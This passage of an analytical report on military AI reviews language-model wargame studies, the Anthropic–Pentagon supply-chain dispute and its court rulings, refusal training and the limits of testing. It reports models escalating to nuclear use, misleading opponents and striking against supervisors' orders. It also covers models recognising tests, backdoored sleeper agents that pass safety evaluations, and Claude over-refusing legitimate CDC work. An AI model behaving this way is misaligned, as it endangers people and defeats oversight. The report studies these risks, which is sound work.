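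Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and does not claim that Maven caused the rise. She concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is correct, but these records could hardly have shown such a benefit even if it existed. If Maven had prevented one misidentification in ten while looser rules doubled the number of strikes, deaths would still have risen by 80 per cent. The study therefore neither supports nor refutes Palantir's claim. The recognition scores count somewhat against it, at least for the older models, because a system that correctly identifies 60 per cent of objects can hardly reduce mistakes unless people who score 84 per cent check its work.

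Better evidence would come from comparing strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so only the military could make that comparison now. The deputy secretary of defence announced in 2026 that Maven would become a program of record, which makes it a permanent part of the budget and secures its long-term use across the armed forces. Once every command plans its strikes with Maven, even the military may have too few strikes without it to make the comparison.

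## Language models in simulated wars

Maven uses a language model to summarise documents for officers who decide what to attack. Researchers have also put language models in charge of countries in wargames, which analysts have long used to study crises that are too rare to learn from directly. A program sends the model a description of its country, the events so far and a list of permitted actions. The model writes out some reasoning and picks from the list. The program works out the consequences, adds them to the description and begins the next turn.

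### Eight nations and 27 actions

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built an early game of this kind. Its eight nations were loosely based on real ones, named after colours, and had some conflicting aims. The same model played all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The instructions said that these actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

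The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of 2ˣ − 4. De-escalation scores −2, a status-quo action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A nation's daily escalation score is the sum of the scores for its actions that day. The researchers ran ten games per model in each of three scenarios. The table shows the neutral scenario, in which no nation had attacked another beforehand.

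| Model | Average escalation score | Violent actions per game | Nuclear actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 16.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. They also kept building up their armed forces. GPT-3.5, playing Red, launched a full nuclear attack on Purple, with the stated reason that Purple's new nuclear weapons threatened Red's security. GPT-4-Base, a raw model without the usual training from human feedback, once justified a nuclear strike with "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues did not consider this model representative of models in public use. They suspect that the models picked up a bias from academic writing on international relations,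 which covers how countries escalate more than how they stop, but they did not test this.

These models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The table still shows how much information a single score leaves out. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Base scored about the same, although GPT-4-Base took 17 times as many nuclear actions. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, even though Llama-2-Chat used violence and GPT-4 never did. Fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike, so the score partly measures how many actions a nation took. Llama-2-Chat took only about a third as many actions in total as GPT-4.

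### Experts in the Taiwan Strait

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to people and language models. A total of 214 national-security experts played in 48 teams, advising an American president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Teams first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games per set-up, writing out a team's discussion before its decision.

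The models chose many of the game's 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-3.5 matched them statistically on 16 actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and more restrained in others. In the opening move, they were more likely to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon select targets automatically. After the misfire, all three were more likely than the experts to increase arms production.

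Unlike a real team, the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which the paper calls "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change its decisions. An army that used such a model to predict how a rival's leaders would behave could therefore get much the same prediction for very different leaders.

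### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, which Payne ranked from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not these values. The side that took the higher-ranked action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. At nuclear levels, there was also a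 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would raise the action by one to three steps, and the opponent would not know it was accidental.

At least one side reached 450, the value of a limited nuclear strike, in 95 per cent of games, and 850, a threat to destroy cities, in 76 per cent. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing 950 and 725. No model used any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal.

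Payne's figure of 95 per cent for tactical nuclear use is probably slightly too high, because it counts every action ranked 450 or higher, and the actions at 850 and 950 are threats. In one game Claude chose the threat against cities because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". Payne records three occasions when such a threat came before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those games ended without a strike, the true figure would be about 17 games in 21, or 81 per cent.

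Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes. The models also misled one another. Claude's low-level actions matched its public signals 84 per cent of the time, but most of its higher-level actions went further than it had announced. A model that misled its own side would be misaligned, but misleading an enemy isn't necessarily misalignment, since a government may well want to do that in a crisis.

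### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups. This table shows average action levels on Payne's scale, and the wins exclude games a model played against itself.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
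| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few games. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Claude and Gemini barely changed their behaviour when there was a deadline. Claude lost more often with one, largely because GPT-5.2 escalated further. The effect of deadlines is therefore evidence about GPT-5.2 rather than about language models in general.

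The games with deadlines also used different stories, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation either. In one, players were told that an enemy nuclear attack was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

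The best evidence that the deadline mattered comes from a race for mineral deposits. The models were told only that whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything, with no mention of nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its two games and 725 in the other, and won both. An appendix also mentions early rounds of the imminent-attack story without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 backed away, but these rounds are not in the list of tournament games. Running each story with and without a deadline would be a fairly easy way to settle the question.

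### Effects of the game's rules

The list of actions can produce high rates of nuclear use even if a model has no settled tendency to escalate. Six of Payne's 30 options rank at 450 or higher, the nuclear level, so a player choosing at random would pick one of them 20 per cent of the time. Games with a deadline lasted 11 turns on average, which gives the two players 22 choices in total. The chance that neither random player ever reaches 450 is 0.8²², or less than 1 per cent. Random players would therefore reach the nuclear level in about 99 per cent of such games, compared with all 12 games for the models.

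The models were not choosing at random, since random choice would have produced a concession more than a quarter of the time and the models never made one. But the share of games with at least one nuclear action rises quickly with the number of turns. A player with a 5 per cent chance of taking such an action at each choice would still take at least one in 79 per cent of games with 30 choices.

The way the winner was decided also encouraged players to escalate. A country that made a concession while its opponent held firm lost territory, and a country that lost enough territory lost the game. Nuclear exchanges destroyed forces on both sides, and if both chose a limited strike, each lost roughly 23 per cent of its conventional forces that turn. But players lost no points for dead civilians or radioactive land, so a model that learned from the results of earlier turns had good reason to escalate.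 Payne finds it puzzling and somewhat alarming that no model ever conceded anything, but the rules explain at least part of this.

Prompt wording also visibly affected the models' responses. Claude, playing a rising power, wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again" and that it therefore had to press its advantage. Payne counts this kind of reasoning as support for a theory about how rising powers behave, but Claude attributed the idea to its instructions. Gemini's habit of presenting itself as unpredictable has a similar source, because the profile of one of the two leaders describes him as unpredictable and dramatic.

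Payne replies that all three models received the same profiles and stories, played both sides, and still behaved differently, which is a good argument against the view that the prompt explains everything. In the same story about reassuring allies, Claude and Gemini reached the threat against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The models seem to have had different tendencies, at least within this game, but how often those tendencies led to nuclear use depended heavily on rules Payne wrote.

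### Told to win

Strategic stability means that neither side in a crisis has a strong reason to strike first. Governments rarely write it into the orders for a particular dispute, because the people who receive those orders already know that avoiding nuclear war matters more than a strip of disputed land. A model told to win the dispute may treat the land as the whole objective. Orders that leave out stability are an incomplete contract of the kind Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe.

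Payne's game also leaves its ultimate objective unstated. He assumed that the players would seek their state's security, perhaps with territory as a proxy, but says the code does not make this explicit. Whether a model was aligned therefore depends on what its government would have wanted. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ended almost level after 40 turns, with no nuclear strike. Payne calls this "mutual passivity producing stalemate". Most governments would consider it the best result of the tournament, but if models are ranked by wins, GPT-5.2's restraint against other models counts as failure.

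Stating the missing aim does not always help. In the Taiwan game, Lamparth and colleagues compared briefings with and without the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American service members, to limit damage to the carrier group and to avoid escalating the crisis. The list made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels and to use the AI weapon fully automatically, and it made GPT-4 less likely to order forces to hold fire. The models may have given most weight to the first priority. If so, they followed the list as written, and a president who cared most about avoiding escalation should have put that first.

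### Instructions, randomness and training

Changing a model's instructions and replaying the game can show whether its behavior comes from incomplete instructions or a persistent tendency. Elbaum and Panter (2025) did this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, a partial replication of Rivera and colleagues' game. They ran ten games of each version, using the neutral scenario and one small model, Mistral-7B.

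| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Ask for a plan that balances aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Lower temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

Asking the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting also eliminated nuclear actions. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the unchanged game had produced only about six across all ten runs. Adding a short summary of research on escalation to the prompt evidently worked less well, lowering the average score by only 8 per cent.

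Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Suppose, to simplify, that a model chooses in a single step between talks, with a probability of 90 per cent, posturing, with 8 per cent, and a nuclear strike, with 2 per cent. Halving the temperature squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 100 per cent, so the chance of a strike falls to about 0.05 per cent. But if a strike had started at 60 per cent and a single alternative at 40, the same change would raise the chance of a strike to 69 per cent. Lowering the temperature makes rare choices rarer and the most likely choice more likely, even when that choice is a strike.

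Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results support a narrower claim, that careful users can reduce escalation in this game. Every version still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so they cannot tell whether the model that escalated less also gave worse advice. They chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test, reasoning that better models should be easier to control, but a more capable model might also find better arguments for striking first.

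*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1. In the study's simulations, models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. If the orders were clear, the strikes would be much better evidence of misalignment than anything in Payne's tournament, where nobody told the models not to escalate.

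There is less evidence on the effects of training. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 took no nuclear actions, while GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, took an average of 20.4 per game. This suggests that such training helps a great deal, although the researchers also gave GPT-4-Base a shorter record of past events because it could read less text at once. Payne suspects that similar training made GPT-5.2 restrained and that a deadline could overcome this restraint, but he notes that outsiders cannot prove this without access to OpenAI's training. If he is right, the restraint would resemble a case of goal misgeneralisation.

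### Real stakes and human players

A simulated war has no real consequences for a model, and the model may detect that the war is simulated. Claude's reasoning included references to "the scenario" and to its "role as aggressor", which suggests that it was playing a part. Models that recognise tests are a problem well beyond wargames. Rivera and colleagues answer that a military user would also have to give a model goals and historical background in a prompt, so the games may still reveal something about the risks. That argument is reasonable for a model that drafts options from a written briefing, but it is weaker support for any particular rate of nuclear use. Rivera and colleagues call their results a proof of concept.

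People also escalate in war games. In the Taiwan game, teams of human experts that opened aggressively were aggressive again in the next move 94 per cent of the time, and teams that opened by de-escalating turned aggressive 65 per cent of the time. The figures were 99 and 73 per cent for GPT-4, and 100 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The models were therefore somewhat more consistently aggressive than the experts. Payne cites this study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people, which is a stronger claim than the study's conclusion that they "can be more aggressive".

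Rivera and colleagues cite other wargames in which people acted more cautiously, and older research that found more nuclear use when computers ran more of the game. Payne compares his models with the historical record, in which no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945, and suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But those leaders were not playing a game, so to show that the models are unusually ready to use nuclear weapons, someone would have to give human players the same 30 options, deadlines and rules for winning territory.

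No state is publicly known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it. He is concerned about the earlier stages of a crisis, when a model might help to choose targets, judge how far an enemy will go or draft messages to it. Rivera and colleagues add that officials with too much information to absorb could rely on the model so heavily that it would in practice be in charge. By the time a president considered using a nuclear weapon, the model's advice could already have removed the peaceful alternatives.

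### Language models on planning staffs

The public record on language models in military planning consists mostly of trials and development projects. Rivera and colleagues cite a July 2023 Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. Matthew Strohmeyer, an Air Force colonel on the testing team, said the armed forces could deploy the technology "in the very near term". At the time, Palantir and Scale AI were building decision systems based on language models for the US government.

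By July 2025, US national-security customers had begun to use language models, including business versions of products such as ChatGPT, according to Elbaum and Panter. Developers were also working on tools to help senior officials plan for different scenarios and compare courses of action. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The request would be much like a wargame prompt, with a goal, a rival and an expectation that the model will suggest an action.

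The Pentagon also has a programme, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. Fujimoto and Benz report that it relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and that one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. AI-processed information could therefore reach the people who command nuclear weapons, even if no language model has any say over their use. A summary that leaves out an enemy's offer to talk could influence their decision as much as a recommendation to strike.

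## Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Seven weeks later he declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain after the company refused a contract term that his order required. The forces were already using Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis and planning. The dispute raises the question of whose intent a military model should follow when the soldier using it, the government, the developer and the law conflict.

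### The January strategy

Hegseth's memo for the Department of War (2026) sets up seven "pace-setting projects". Three concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology experts to test new tactics. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two concern intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn findings about enemy technology into weapons within hours, and Project Grant deals with deterrence. The remaining two are GenAI.mil, which gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents, which automates office work. Each project has one accountable leader, who had six months to produce a first demonstration.

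Hegseth sees military AI as a race. He argues that commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's has fallen behind, so he wants the newest ones in service within 30 days of their public release. He expects small teams that give tools to operators and get feedback within days to learn faster than a central planning office, and he thinks early failures speed up the learning. He therefore considers slow approval a danger in itself and holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

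The memo lists testing and certification among the processes that delay new systems, along with contracting, hiring and data-sharing rules. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. Officials had 180 days to start writing "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts, and the department must use models free of company policies that could limit lawful military applications. Hegseth also bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers.

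Hegseth is right that delay does harm. Suppose one new model in 20 has a serious fault, and a two-month test would catch half of these faults. The test would prevent one failure for every 40 models, so it is worth the wait only if a failure would do more than 40 times as much damage as the delay. An agent that helps to choose targets could easily do that much damage, while a chatbot that garbles a travel form would do far less, but his sentence about alignment covers both.

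The memo also requires the Pentagon's AI office to measure how fast each project deploys its tools, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and mission effect. Use is a proxy for better decisions but much easier to count, so project leaders may be tempted to focus on increasing it.

### The two uses Anthropic excluded

The fullest public account of the negotiations is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic was already an established supplier. It had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

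In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, supports partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. He thinks fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, may one day prove critical, but he says today's models are "simply not reliable enough" for them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and says it did not accept.

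Amodei objects to surveillance because, he argues, the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and analysts could never read them all, but AI could combine them into a profile of every person in the country.

The reliability argument is easier for a supplier to defend than the surveillance argument. An aircraft maker can state a maximum safe speed without claiming a veto over the air force, and developers usually know their models' weaknesses better than buyers do. The reliability argument gained some support in July, when Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The surveillance argument is partly moral. Amodei calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and a company that refuses a lawful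 use for that reason is applying its own values.

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials and the law should decide what the armed forces may do, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. A company also can't foresee every emergency when it writes a usage policy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the court that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time to request an exception. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about one minute to decide, and a crew facing a real missile would not have time to make such a call.

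Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, an absolute ban on autonomous weapons could lead to deaths if an enemy sent too many drones for people to approve each shot.

### The supply-chain label

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which could force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

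At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this wider ban.

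The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, the US law on the armed forces, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) lets an agency exclude a company's products from its contracts and subcontracts. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a contractor must remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing.

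Michael had set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Michael also said that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain, a remark that some articles wrongly attribute to Amodei. Two days after the date on his memo, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

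### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, for use on classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract still allows "all lawful purposes", and relies on existing rules to reconcile this with the red lines. For example, it bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic's exclusion would have applied even where no rule required human control.

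OpenAI also relies on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the filters, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a cloud model could still choose targets for a connected drone. The filters and the contract therefore have to prevent the model from doing so.

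OpenAI says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stand today. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the clause on human control has no date. This could matter because the directive is not a statute, and the January memo lets a board waive non-statutory rules.

On 2 March the two sides added that the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans in the United States, including with purchased data. This covers much of the gap Amodei had described, but not another concern Anthropic had raised, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

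US official Jeremy Lewin said Anthropic had rejected the same compromise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI opposed the supply-chain label and said it did not know why Anthropic could not accept the terms.

OpenAI's deal weakens the part of the Pentagon's case that concerns a vendor's technical control. OpenAI can change the filters on a military system while it is in use, whereas Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, so OpenAI's control would pose the greater danger. The Pentagon could reply that OpenAI has less reason to use that control against it because OpenAI agreed that law and policy set the limits.

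### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California interpreted this to mean covert acts, not an open disagreement about contract terms. Anthropic also cannot access a model that the Pentagon has installed. A deployed Claude model does not change, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test any new version before it completely replaces the old one. The government dropped its claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box"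 model.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation on 25 September by two votes to one. FASCSA refers to "any person" rather than an adversary. Mondaq reports that the majority thought Claude's training could itself constrain military operations, even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. On this reading, a supplier can be designated without a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

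The different wording of the laws explains much of the split, but the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin concluded that it had punished Anthropic for public criticism, which violated the company's right to free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

In his announcement, Hegseth complained of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", which supports Lin's reading. The government's best answer is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the term.

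On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

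The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Lin's permanent injunction therefore blocks the Section 3252 designation. The FASCSA designation remains in force and is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon contracts. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the FASCSA designation as an active requirement.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He said that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which appears to be a repost from another site. These limits are much broader than the two in the court record and are hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in February that the Pentagon was already using Claude for operational planning.

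### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to continue text, which doesn't settle which requests it will refuse. Developers then train it on sample conversations that include refusals. They also collect judgements on which of two answers is better and train the model to favour the preferred kind. OpenAI's researchers used a similar method with video clips of the robot arm. Some developers, including Anthropic, also have a model make these judgements using written principles.

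Suppose that, when asked how a detonator works, a partly trained model refuses to answer 20 per cent of the time, which is odds of one to four. In a simple version of the method, training multiplies these odds by the judges' odds of preferring a refusal. If nine in ten judges prefer a refusal, the odds become nine to four, and the model refuses 69 per cent of the time. If the judges are army engineers and nine in ten prefer an answer, the odds fall to one to 36, and the model refuses less than 3 per cent of the time. The model's behaviour therefore depends on whom the developer chose as judges, even when the question and the method are the same.

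Training of this kind can also go further than anyone wanted. A model that has learned to refuse questions about poisoning people might also refuse an army doctor who asks about nerve-agent antidotes. This would be goal misgeneralisation, since the developer wanted the model to refuse harmful requests but it learned to refuse requests that sound harmful. Engineers can't simply delete what the model has learned, so they have to train it again, or change its instructions and see whether that helps.

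A contract term binds the customer but has no effect on what the model does. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's limits on military use as purely contractual, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them. But Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built them into the model.

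Both accounts may be partly right. The government version, Claude Gov, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. However, Anthropic trains its models to follow human values, and that training could lead them to refuse requests whatever the contract's terms.

For a soldier, an exclusion written into the contract is safer than a refusal trained into the model. A military lawyer can read the contract before an operation and choose another tool, but a refusal may first appear during the operation. The Pentagon's concern about the model's values is therefore more serious than its complaint about the contract. But deleting the two exclusions from the contract would not, by itself, have changed any of Claude's answers.

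### Evidence of harm from refusals

The government's main example of a refusal comes from a civilian agency. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Lin writes that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing in the record suggests the CDC was unhappy with the result.

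The D.C. Circuit gave the episode more weight. According to Steptoe, the majority treated it as evidence that the Pentagon could reasonably fear for soldiers' lives if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court relied on past refusals even though Anthropic had since resolved them. The episode shows that Claude can refuse legitimate government work, but not that a refusal has ever harmed a military operation.

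The government also cited a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive, who Michael told the court had questioned the use of Claude in an operation when speaking to another software vendor. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Steptoe's summary of the Washington ruling may describe the same episode, but in that version Anthropic went further and asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. Neither account involves a model refusing a task.

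The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, Freedom Bunker reports, citing CNBC. Claude was part of the Maven targeting system at the time. The Pentagon evidently found Claude dependable enough to keep using in combat, though this does not prove that it never refused a request.

Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. The Pentagon could give Claude Gov and its competitors the same few thousand lawful military requests and count the refusals. It would also need to record how long each refusal delayed the work, because a single refusal could be disastrous for a crew under attack, even if five a day might be a minor nuisance to a planning staff that can rephrase its questions.

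### Whose intent counts

This table gives four imagined requests to a military chatbot and what each party would want the chatbot to do. The government in the table is also imaginary. OpenAI says the real Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

| Request | Soldier | Government | Developer | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the weak points of an enemy tank | Answer | Answer | Answer | Permits it |
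| Delete a mistaken strike from the records | Answer | Refuse | Refuse | Forbids it |
| Profile Americans from purchased location data | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Permits it |
| Draft an order to shoot prisoners | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Forbids it |

Refusing to discuss the tank would help no one, including the model's developer. But a model that complied with every request would delete the record of the strike, which the soldier's own commanders would not want. The Pentagon therefore also needs the model to be trained to refuse some requests. An "any lawful use" clause cannot ensure this, because it governs what people may do with the model, not how the model responds.

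The two sides of the real dispute disagree over the profiles. A model that refused a lawful order to build them would probably be misaligned under Browne and Bailey's definition of alignment, which starts from what commanders set, but the refusal could count as alignment under the Pentagon AI office's broader definition. Neither definition specifies who should prevail when a lawful order conflicts with the values a developer has trained into the model.

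Everyone involved in the dispute over Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons wants such a weapon to hit the right target. They disagree about whether a given model can do so. Tests could in principle settle that question, unlike the question of whether a government should profile its citizens. Amodei's own argument implies that Anthropic should drop the limit once a model passes such tests.

The strongest objection to Anthropic's position on surveillance is that a private company is using its own judgement to decide what the law leaves open. But "any lawful use" also leaves those decisions to someone's judgement, usually that of the Pentagon's leaders and lawyers. Congress has a better claim to decide than either Anthropic or the Pentagon. If Congress required a warrant for purchased location data, an analyst who asked for the profiles would get much the same answer under the Pentagon's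 clause as under Anthropic's exclusion.

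## Transparency and testing

Tests could help to settle the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over reliability, but only if testers can tell how a model will behave outside the test. A commander in battle mostly needs information about the recommendation on the screen. Investigators need a record of what the system produced and what people did with it, and the public needs enough of that record to judge whether the armed forces are following their own rules.

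### What a passing score leaves out

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can pass any test that resembles its training, as the CoinRun agent did. Such tests can also miss ordinary weaknesses in skill. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes a target-recognition system that the US Air Force tested in 2021. The system correctly detected missile threats only 25 per cent of the time, because the test footage was shot from a different angle than its training footage. A test using the original angle would not have revealed this weakness.

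More trials give better evidence of a system's reliability, but only in conditions like those tested. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure, so 300 clean runs are fairly good evidence that the true failure rate in those conditions is below 1 per cent. If the system fails whenever there is snow on the ground, 300 runs in July would not expose the fault.

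Anthropic's researchers trained "sleeper agents", language models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input and then acted harmfully. According to CNAS, these models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. The researchers planted this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces it. But an enemy with access to a supplier could plant similar behaviour, and the buyer's usual tests might not find it.

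### Models that recognise tests

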